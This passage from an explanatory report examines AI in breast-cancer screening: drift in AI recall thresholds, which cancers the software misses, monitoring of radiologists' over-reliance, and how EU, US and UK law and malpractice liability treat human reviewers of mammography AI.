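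### When the AI or the images change

An audit must also track the AI's performance, because the same amount of deference does more harm if the AI starts to miss more cancers. A service can first run the software without showing anyone its output, and compare its results with the readers' decisions. *A Prospective Analysis of Screen Detected Cancers* (Smith, Walker-Stabeler and colleagues, 2024) describes an eight-month test of this kind in South Birmingham. Human readers recalled 416 women, 78 of whom had cancer. Seventy-eight is a small number for estimating an AI's miss rate. If the AI had missed eight of those cancers, for example, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 5% to 19%.

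Local tests can still reveal serious problems. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *Study: AI still not ready for routine use in mammography*, radiologists in Derby and Burton found that an AI recalled more women than human readers did and missed significantly more cancers. They concluded that the software needed a lot of fine-tuning before routine use.

Google's NHS researchers had to correct their AI's threshold about two weeks after they switched the AI on. They had set the threshold using mammograms from around 2016, then ran the AI on 9,266 new cases from 12 sites in two London screening services between November 2023 and February 2024. The table shows the share of women that the AI and the first human reader would have recalled.

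| | Service 1: AI | Service 1: first reader | Service 2: AI | Service 2: first reader |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original threshold | 11.3% | 3.8% | 12.3% | 5.3% |
| New threshold | 6.7% | 4.7% | 10% | 4.7% |

The researchers wanted the AI's recall rate to be no more than two percentage points above the first reader's. With the new threshold, the AI just met that target at the first service, but at the second its recall rate was still more than five points above the first reader's.

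The AI still ranked images with cancer above those without it as well as before, so the main problem was the threshold the researchers had set for recalling women. One likely cause was a newer model of mammography machine. In the older data, the AI had recalled 10.9% of women screened on that model and 6.3% of those screened on its predecessor. Human readers had also become less likely to recall women over the eight years.

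The researchers used the recall rate because they did not yet know which women would develop cancer. This measure works well when the AI starts to flag too many women. If a shift in the images made the AI flag too few, the recall rate would fall, which could look like an improvement, but the AI would be marking more cancers as "normal" and readers might rely on those results.

Checking the AI's sensitivity directly would take longer, because screening found only 73 cancers among the 9,266 women. If the AI's sensitivity for such cancers had fallen from 91% to 85%, it would have missed about 11 of them instead of about seven, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The researchers also found that results varied considerably from week to week, and that two months of data was too little to check whether the AI worked equally well for different groups of women.

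Other services could face similar shifts. *A National Audit of Mammography Systems Settings* covered 498 machines, the majority of those in the British breast screening programme, and found that their image-processing versions, settings and radiation doses varied. The audit did not test how these differences affect AI, but according to the paper, developers may have trained their products on older images that differ from a hospital's current ones.

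Updates to the AI can also change which cancers it misses. The Norwegian comparison *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model* found that an update raised 23 of 200 interval cancers to the top score and removed 24 from it, leaving the total almost unchanged. Among 737 cancers found at screening, 58 gained the top score and 11 lost it, including three that both radiologists had considered at least moderately suspicious. A reader who had learned the old version's weaknesses might therefore trust the new one in the wrong cases. After each update, a programme should run the new version on its stored test cases and replace any inserted cancers that the AI no longer misses.

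### Which cancers does AI miss?

There is less evidence on AI errors than the number of accuracy studies suggests. Zeng, Houssami and colleagues (2024), in *Frequency and characteristics of errors by artificial intelligence (AI)*, found seven studies that reported AI errors in real screening mammograms, with 447,676 examinations in total. Only three described the cancers the AI missed. All seven were retrospective, and five tested versions of the same product, Transpara, which scores mammograms from 1 to 10.

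Raising the AI's threshold from 3 to 9 increased missed cancers from about two to about 12 per 10,000 examinations, but reduced the share of women wrongly flagged from 72% to 11%.

The largest of the three studies that described missed cancers came from Norway. At a threshold of 9, the AI missed 113 of 205 interval cancers (55%) and 99 of 752 cancers that radiologists had found at screening (13%). The 99 screen-detected cancers matter most for an audit of over-reliance because the radiologists had found them without AI. If they had always deferred to the AI, they would have missed about eight more cancers per 10,000 examinations.

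In that study, 88% of the cancers the AI missed were invasive, compared with 84% of those it detected, so it was not missing only the less serious ones. The missed tumours tended to be smaller. In a Swedish study, six of the seven missed cancers appeared as masses with spiky edges in dense breasts.

Later research also suggests that small masses are a weak point for AI. In the French experiment, the AI missed eight of 95 cancers. Seven appeared as masses, and the eight averaged 10 mm across, compared with 16 mm for all the cancers. Each of 15 cancers was missed by at least one of the five human first readers. These included more asymmetries and more lobular cancers, which start in the milk-producing glands, than the cancers the AI missed. In the Norwegian comparison of software versions, 37% of the invasive cancers that scored below 10 with both versions appeared as plain masses, compared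 with 14% of those that scored 10 with both. Products may differ in their weaknesses, but small masses would be a reasonable first set of test cases.

Zeng and colleagues found little evidence on other kinds of error. One study reported whether the AI had failed to process any images, and found no failures. One examined whether the AI had marked the wrong place. Location errors matter for an audit because a high score can hide them. An audit based only on scores would have credited the AI in *Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* with detecting seven interval cancers for which it had marked the wrong place.

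### Do existing monitoring schemes measure over-reliance?

Hospitals can report incidents involving medical devices, but staff report few of them. According to *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence*, such reports are unlikely to be enough to monitor AI. They are especially unlikely to reveal over-reliance. If the AI and the reader both miss a tumour, staff will usually see an ordinary interval cancer and have no obvious reason to report the software. The problems in Derby and London were found because researchers and radiologists were testing the AI. A regulator or manufacturer can withdraw a faulty product, but a reader may defer too much to software that works exactly as its maker described.

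The American College of Radiology (ACR) launched Assess-AI, a national registry for monitoring AI, in November 2024. According to ACR (2024), the registry tracks imaging equipment, protocols and software versions, and measures how often the AI's results match the radiologists' reports. A language model extracts the findings from the reports, and hospitals can compare their results with national figures (ACR, 2024).

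A registry that compares the AI's output with radiologists' reports can reveal a sudden change in the AI, but over-reliance can make the results look better. Radiologists who see the AI's output before writing their reports and defer to it will agree with it more often, which raises the match rate. To measure over-reliance, the registry would also need the radiologists' judgement from before they saw the output, or the patient's eventual diagnosis.

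In 2026 the council of the American College of Radiology (ACR) approved its first practice parameter, a formal professional standard, for imaging AI. The ACR's advice includes keeping a list of all AI tools and their versions, testing them locally, watching for drift and defining "stop rules", the conditions under which a hospital stops using a tool. A programme could also base a stop rule on reader behaviour, for example by suspending "normal" tags if readers missed too many inserted cancers.

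One objective of Britain's EDITH trial is to develop a method of monitoring AI for a national rollout. Its ISRCTN entry also lists AI failure rates as an outcome, and the investigators plan to test the participating AI systems on images from each make of mammography machine. The entry does not yet specify a measure of over-reliance, and the European Commission's report of the first meeting of its network of screening centres does not mention one either.

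FAMOS, a British monitoring platform, comes closer. It tracks changes in the images, in the AI's results and in how often clinicians agree with the AI. Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026), in *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, tested it in a simulation with old chest X-rays from two NHS organisations. Four readers at each site accepted or rejected the AI's findings on 180 X-rays, in ten sessions over three months. Some of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, which makes the platform.

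Agreement did not change at the site where the readers were experienced radiographers. At the other site, where they were senior trainee radiologists, the odds of agreement rose by about 8% with each session, which in the model corresponds to a rise from about 71% agreement in the first session to 83% in the last. The trainees did the work alongside their clinical duties, while the radiographers had dedicated sessions.

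The researchers also used a control chart, a tool from industrial quality control, to follow each reader at the second site. It adds up the differences between the reader's decisions and the expected rate of agreement:

*C* = Σ(*x* − 0.70)

*x* is 1 when the reader accepts the AI's output and 0 when they reject it. The running total stays near zero for a reader who agrees 70% of the time, and rises by about 18 points over 180 images for one who agrees 80% of the time. One trainee's total rose almost to the upper limit and another's fell, but no trainee's total crossed either limit, which would have indicated a clear change.

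The paper's abstract suggests that the rising agreement was a sign of automation bias. Its discussion is more cautious, because the researchers did not know which of the AI's findings were correct. The trainees might have been deferring more to the AI, or might have learned that it was usually right. The X-rays also differed from session to session, so later ones may have been easier. Adding cases with known diagnoses would help distinguish these explanations.

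The platform in the test kept some of its raw monitoring data for only 30 days, and the data from the second site was gone by the time the researchers tried to extract it. A breast screening programme that wants to link readers' decisions to interval cancers would have to keep its records for at least two or three years.

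## What do the law and liability rules ask of the human reviewer?

Safety rules apply to screening software and the hospitals that use it before anyone is harmed, and liability rules determine who pays if someone is. In the European Union, the main safety rules for screening AI are the Medical Device Regulation, which has applied since 2021, and the AI Act of 2024. The AI Act mentions automation bias by name, but most of its duties for medical devices do not apply until August 2028.

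### How EU law classifies screening software

The Medical Device Regulation divides devices into classes I, IIa, IIb and III, from lowest to highest risk. Rule 11 puts software that provides information for diagnosis or treatment in class IIa or higher. It is in class IIb if the decisions it informs could lead to a serious deterioration in someone's health, and in class III if they could lead to death or irreversible harm. For class IIa and above, the maker needs a certificate from a notified body, an independent organisation that inspects products before they go on sale.

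Under the AI Act, an AI system is high-risk if it is a medical device, or a safety component of one, and the device needs this kind of outside assessment. Software that marks tumours or tags mammograms as "normal" meets both conditions, regardless of how many radiologists read the images. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high risk* (2026) describes how these devices kept this status through the 2026 negotiations over the Act. The Act also covers makers outside the EU that sell there, as Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains.

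The Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to reduce the risk of user error through design, taking into account users' training and working conditions. It does not mention automation bias, so it leaves notified bodies to judge whether to treat over-reliance as a foreseeable user error and ask for evidence about it.

### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the AI Act requires makers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The people who do this must be able to:

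- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions
- remain aware of "the possible tendency of automatically relying or over-relying" on its output, which the article calls automation bias
- interpret the output correctly
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system
- stop the system safely.

The article requires the maker to help reviewers stay aware of automation bias, but not to show that they resist it. A warning in the manual and a short course might be enough to comply, although videos about AI's pitfalls made no significant difference to radiologists' errors in the experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues. The article's general requirement of effective oversight could justify stronger measures, such as hiding the AI's result until the reviewer has recorded her own. European standards are supposed to settle such details,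 but they are late.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act allows human oversight to vary with the system's risks, its autonomy and the setting, and does not require a person to read every image. For some systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, it requires two people to confirm a match separately. It has no such rule for medical images, so double reading of mammograms depends on national rules and professional guidelines.

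### What hospitals have to do

Article 26 requires organisations that use high-risk AI, including hospitals and private clinics, to follow the maker's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system. If they have reason to think it poses a risk, they must suspend its use and alert the maker and the authorities.

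Hospitals that control the system's automatic logs must keep them for at least six months. Logs kept for only six months would be of little use for an audit based on interval cancers. The Act does not specifically require the logs to include the reader's judgement before she saw the AI's result.

Article 4 of the EU AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, originally required makers and users of AI to do their best to ensure that their staff had sufficient AI literacy. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) replaced this with a duty to "support the development" of AI literacy, and states that nobody has to guarantee any particular level. The stated reason was the burden on organisations, particularly small ones. A hospital could therefore comply by offering its radiologists a suitable course, without testing whether they can recognise the software's mistakes.

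### Which EU duties apply in December 2026?

The same amending regulation, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the high-risk duties because standards and national authorities were not ready.

| Rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Medical Device Regulation | Applies |
| AI Act, Article 4 (AI literacy) | Applies, with the weaker wording |
| AI Act, Article 14 (design for oversight) | Applies to medical devices from 2 August 2028 |
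| AI Act, Article 26 (duties of hospitals) | Applies to medical devices from 2 August 2028 |
| Reform of the device rules | Still a proposal |

Many products may avoid the high-risk duties after 2028. A maker that has put even one unit of a model on the market before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting those duties, as long as the design does not change significantly. *EU’s AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* (Soares, 2026) quotes Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, who called this "a loophole" and warned that it rewards companies for selling risky systems early. The exemption could also discourage makers of screening software from releasing major updates, since a significant design change would bring the product under the full rules.

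Systems intended for public authorities have to comply by 2 August 2030 even if they have not changed. The Act does not define "public authorities", so guidance or a court case may be needed to settle which public hospitals this covers. A private clinic could use an older product indefinitely without any duties under Article 26.

The duties that take effect may also be narrower than the Act suggests. By 2 August 2027, the Commission must specify where device law already gives equal protection, so that device makers do not have to follow the matching part of the AI Act. The Commission can do this for Article 14 but not for Article 26. Since the device rules do not mention automation bias, it would need to explain how they protect against it equally well.

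The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2025) would go further by moving medical devices from Section A to Section B of the AI Act's first annex. Devices in Section B can still be high-risk, but Articles 4, 14 and 26 would no longer apply to them directly. Simmons & Simmons' *EC proposes changes to AI in vitro medical device regulation* explains that the high-risk requirements would apply only if the Commission later added them through separate legal acts.

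The European Parliament tried to make a similar change during the 2026 negotiations. MedTech Europe, the industry's trade association, describes the aim in its *AI Digital Health Newsletter* as a single route to compliance. Health Action International objected in *Medical AI at Risk* (2026) that medical AI would keep its high-risk label but lose any meaningful duties. The final regulation moved machinery to Section B and left medical devices in Section A.

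The debate has now shifted to the reform of the medical device rules. The Council of the European Union's *Regulation to simplify rules on medical and in vitro diagnostic devices* (2026), a progress report from June, records that several governments support limiting how the AI Act applies to devices, while some want to change the Commission's powers to set AI requirements. Parliament aims to vote on its position in early 2027. Hospitals therefore do not know whether Article 26 will ever apply to their screening software.

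### The United States

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates screening AI as a medical device. Most makers bring a product to market by showing that it is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. A new type of lower-risk device can use a separate route, as the retinopathy system IDx-DR did in 2018. Makers of software that marks suspicious areas on images must show that it improves readers' performance. A product can pass this test even if readers do worse on the few cancers it misses, as long as they do better overall.

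Federal law on mammography also requires a qualified physician to interpret the images. A clinic can let an authorised AI give a retinopathy result without a doctor, but it cannot do the same with a mammogram.

The FDA's 2026 guidance on decision-support software concerns programs that fall outside device law, and it is not binding. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that Congress exempted such software in 2016, provided it meets four criteria, and that the FDA revised its reading of those criteria in January 2026.

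Under the first criterion, software that analyses a medical image remains a device, and the FDA names computer-aided detection as an example. A program that uses only the patient's record can be exempt. For instance, it might use family history, earlier mammogram results and a gene linked to breast cancer to suggest that the doctor consider an ultrasound scan. If it analysed the mammogram itself, it would need authorisation.

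The fourth criterion requires that clinicians be able to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on it. The FDA recommends that makers describe in plain language how the software works, which data they used and how well it performed in clinical studies. The software should also alert the clinician if patient information is missing or corrupted.

According to the guidance, automation bias can lead to errors of both commission and omission, and it increases when a decision is urgent because the clinician has too little time to consider other information. Software for critical, time-sensitive decisions therefore cannot be exempt.

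The guidance's focus on urgency does not fit screening well. A mammogram can usually wait for days, but the readers in Taib's study still missed cancers that the AI had not marked, and the medical students in the experiment by Lyell and colleagues showed automation bias without interruptions. The test of independent review applies only to software that seeks an exemption. Mammography AI has to pass the FDA's device review instead, so the design of the reader studies matters more than the guidance.

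### The United Kingdom

The AI Act does not apply in Great Britain, where the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) oversees medical devices under regulations from 2002. These follow older EU law and put much diagnostic software in the lowest class, where makers can declare their own products compliant. The MHRA has proposed higher classes for such software. Many products in British hospitals have nevertheless been through the EU's assessment, because Great Britain accepts the CE mark. Since June 2025, makers have also had stricter duties to monitor their devices after sale.

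When English hospitals introduce health software, NHS safety standards require the hospitals themselves to identify the hazards and record how they will control them. A hospital could list over-reliance on the AI as a hazard and control it by, for example, hiding the AI's result from one reader.

Approval as a device does not bring a product into a national screening programme. The UK National Screening Committee advises ministers in all four nations on which programmes to offer and how to change them. In a review for the committee, Freeman, Geppert and colleagues (2021) found that 34 of 36 AI systems in three large studies were less accurate than a single radiologist, and all 36 were less accurate than two or more radiologists deciding together. They concluded the evidence was not good enough to use AI in breast screening. Software has improved since then, and the EDITH trial should provide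 much better evidence.

The committee's approach suits over-reliance better than device approval because it looks at the whole programme. A device regulator mainly considers whether a product is safe and works as its maker describes. The committee can also examine what happens to women when the AI replaces a reader.

In September 2025, the MHRA set up a National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare to recommend new rules. Its call for evidence included a question on how to divide responsibility among regulators, companies, healthcare organisations and individual clinicians. British law still does not specify how to divide it when a radiologist accepts a wrong "normal" tag.

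### Who pays when the AI and the reader both miss a cancer?

A patient in the EU may be able to claim against the software's maker, the hospital or both. EU countries must apply the revised Product Liability Directive to products put on the market after 9 December 2026. It defines software as a product, which the 1985 directive left unclear. A patient doesn't have to prove that the maker was careless, but must show that the product was defective and that the defect caused the harm.

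A missed cancer does not prove that the software was defective, because an AI with a sensitivity of 90% misses one cancer in ten even when it works as its maker described. The patient would have a stronger case if an update had made the software miss more cancers than the maker stated. She might also argue that the display encouraged over-reliance, because courts must consider how people can reasonably be expected to use a product.

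The directive makes complex products easier to challenge. A court can order the maker to disclose evidence, and can presume a defect if the maker refuses. It can also presume a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the patient shows that the defect or link is likely.

Under the directive, the maker cannot reduce its liability to the patient by pointing out that a radiologist also missed the tumour. If the software was defective and the defect caused the harm, the patient can claim the full amount from the maker, which can then try to recover a share from the hospital under national law.

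Claims against clinicians and hospitals usually depend on negligence. The patient has to show that the clinician's care fell below the standard of a reasonably competent colleague, and that competent care would have left the patient better off. The European Commission proposed a separate directive to make claims about AI-related fault easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025.

English courts ask whether a responsible body of medical opinion would support what the clinician did, and whether that opinion is logical. They applied a demanding version of this test in *Penney v East Kent Health Authority* (1999), in which women developed cervical cancer after screeners had reported their smears as negative. The courts accepted that a screener should call a smear negative only with "absolute confidence", and found the health authority liable. On that reasoning, it would be hard to defend a reader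 who had doubts about a mammogram but dropped them because of the AI's "normal" tag.

Competent radiologists overlook some tumours that are visible in retrospect, so a miss is not necessarily negligent. *Error and discrepancy in radiology* describes how difficult this is to explain to a jury. Once someone has pointed out a tumour, it looks obvious, and the original miss seems less excusable. An AI mark in the patient's file could strengthen that impression, because it shows that the software marked the spot at the time.

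Courts have had little opportunity to decide such cases. *The impact of the introduction of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2020 paper on the UK and Ireland, reported that courts seemed reluctant to hold developers liable for healthcare AI. Clinicians therefore had reason to expect to be blamed themselves.

### How mock jurors judge a radiologist who overruled the AI

In an experiment published in 2025, Michael Bernstein and colleagues tested how a jury might respond. More than 1,300 members of the public read about two radiologists being sued, one for missing bleeding in the brain and one for missing lung cancer. The researchers randomly varied what participants learned about AI. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) and AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?* give the share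 who sided with the patient.

| What participants learned | Brain bleed | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 56% | 65.2% |
| The AI also missed it | 50% | 63.5% |
| The AI also missed it, and how often its negative results are wrong | About 33% | 56.4% |
| The AI found it | 72.9% | 78.7% |
| The AI found it, and half of its positive results are wrong | 48.8% | 73.1% |

When the AI had found the abnormality, the share who sided with the patient rose by about 17 percentage points in the first case and 13.5 in the second. Bernstein calls this an "AI penalty". Agreeing with a wrong AI did not clearly protect the radiologist, since the small differences from the group without AI could be due to chance.

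Information about the AI's error rate helped the radiologist considerably in the brain case and less in the cancer case. A breast screening programme could present even more striking figures. In the Scottish GEMINI study, more than 99% of the AI flags sent to the extra review did not lead to a cancer diagnosis.

In a follow-up, 282 participants read one of two versions of another case in which a radiologist missed a brain bleed that the AI had flagged. *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice* reports that 106 of 142 participants (about 75%) sided with the patient when the radiologist had read the scan once, after seeing the AI's result, compared with 74 of 140 (53%) when the radiologist had read it both before and after. Participants may have valued the extra reading or the independent first opinion, and the experiment could not separate the two.

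Judging the image before seeing the AI's output may protect a radiologist in court, whether or not it improves accuracy. A hospital would need a record of that first judgement to prove it happened and to audit over-reliance on the AI.

### Could fear of blame make clinicians follow the AI?

Suppose the AI flags a mammogram and the radiologist sees nothing suspicious. If the radiologist recalls the patient and finds no cancer, the patient has an anxious wait and perhaps a biopsy, but is unlikely to sue. If the radiologist clears her and she later develops cancer, the file will show that the AI was right. Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception* quotes Grayson Baird, who worked on both experiments, as saying of the AI that "the cost of disagreeing with it is too high". He added that patients have extra tests as a result.

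This pressure would mainly cause commission errors. If the panels in the British arbitration study by Warren and colleagues had accepted every AI flag, nearly all the extra recalls would have been of women without cancer. But fear of blame explains omission errors poorly. A radiologist who drops her suspicion because the AI marked nothing takes a legal risk, and the mock jurors gave her little credit for agreeing with the AI.

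The experiments measured jurors' views, not radiologists' behaviour. Participants judged written summaries without hearing expert witnesses or discussing the case with other jurors, and the patient always came to serious harm. The brain scans were urgent, and the patients were already ill. The team's earlier chest X-ray experiment provides a little evidence on behaviour. In it, radiologists followed slightly more false alarms when they believed the AI's result would stay on file.

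A survey experiment about treatment supports a similar conclusion. Health Imaging's *Radiologists who follow AI-based recommendations may be safer from malpractice liability* describes how 2,000 American adults judged doctors who had accepted or rejected an AI's advice. The researchers concluded that doctors who follow AI advice to give a non-standard treatment probably face less legal risk than many people assume.

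The effect may be weaker outside the United States. In England, a judge normally decides medical negligence claims without a jury, and the NHS pays compensation for mistakes by its own staff. An English radiologist still faces some pressure because she risks a complaint, an investigation or damage to her reputation.

### Do human oversight rules improve decisions?

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the legal scholar and data scientist Ben Green examined 41 such policies and argued that people are mostly unable to do what the policies expect, because they cannot reliably tell when an algorithm is wrong. He also argued that the policies make faulty algorithms seem acceptable and let agencies and software makers shift responsibility to the person who reviews the output. Green wants institutions to show, before they adopt an algorithm, that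 it is suitable for the task and that evidence supports the proposed form of oversight.

Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024) are more hopeful. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, they argue that oversight can work if the reviewer has the power to change the outcome, enough information about the situation, enough self-control and the right intentions. In a screening unit, that means the reviewer needs authority to override the AI, a proper view of the images, and enough time and rest to concentrate. The reviewer should also be trying to help the patient, and fear of a lawsuit can interfere with that.

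Evidence from screening supports both positions. When Taib's readers used the AI, they found far fewer of the cancers it missed than they did without it, as Green would expect. But German radiologists rejected many of the safety-net alerts and found 204 cancers after accepting others, so they were not approving whatever the software suggested. Green studied government algorithms in general, and a radiologist with years of training has more to contribute than an official who has to check a score without independent evidence.

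The rules provide some of the conditions that Sterz and colleagues describe.

| What the reviewer needs | What the rules provide | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | Articles 14 and 26 let reviewers override the AI | Whether a reasonable override protects them from blame |
| Information | Article 14 requires an output that they can interpret | Whether they see the images that the AI cleared |
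| Time | Article 26 requires "necessary support" | How many images they may have to read in a session |

The rules are weakest on how much time reviewers get. A hospital could train its radiologists and give them full authority to overrule the AI, then set a workload that leaves a few seconds for each "normal" image. Neither article sets a limit that would clearly forbid this. If a radiologist then missed a cancer, the hospital might still have to pay, but its records would show a trained reviewer who had been free to disagree, so the miss would look like her personal failure. This is the shift of responsibility that Green describes.

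Green's demand for evidence would be practical in screening. A regulator could ask makers to test readers on cancers that the software misses, with and without its output, and to publish the result alongside the average. Neither Article 14 nor the FDA's guidance specifically requires such a test. A screening committee could ask for this test before allowing one reader and an AI to replace two readers.
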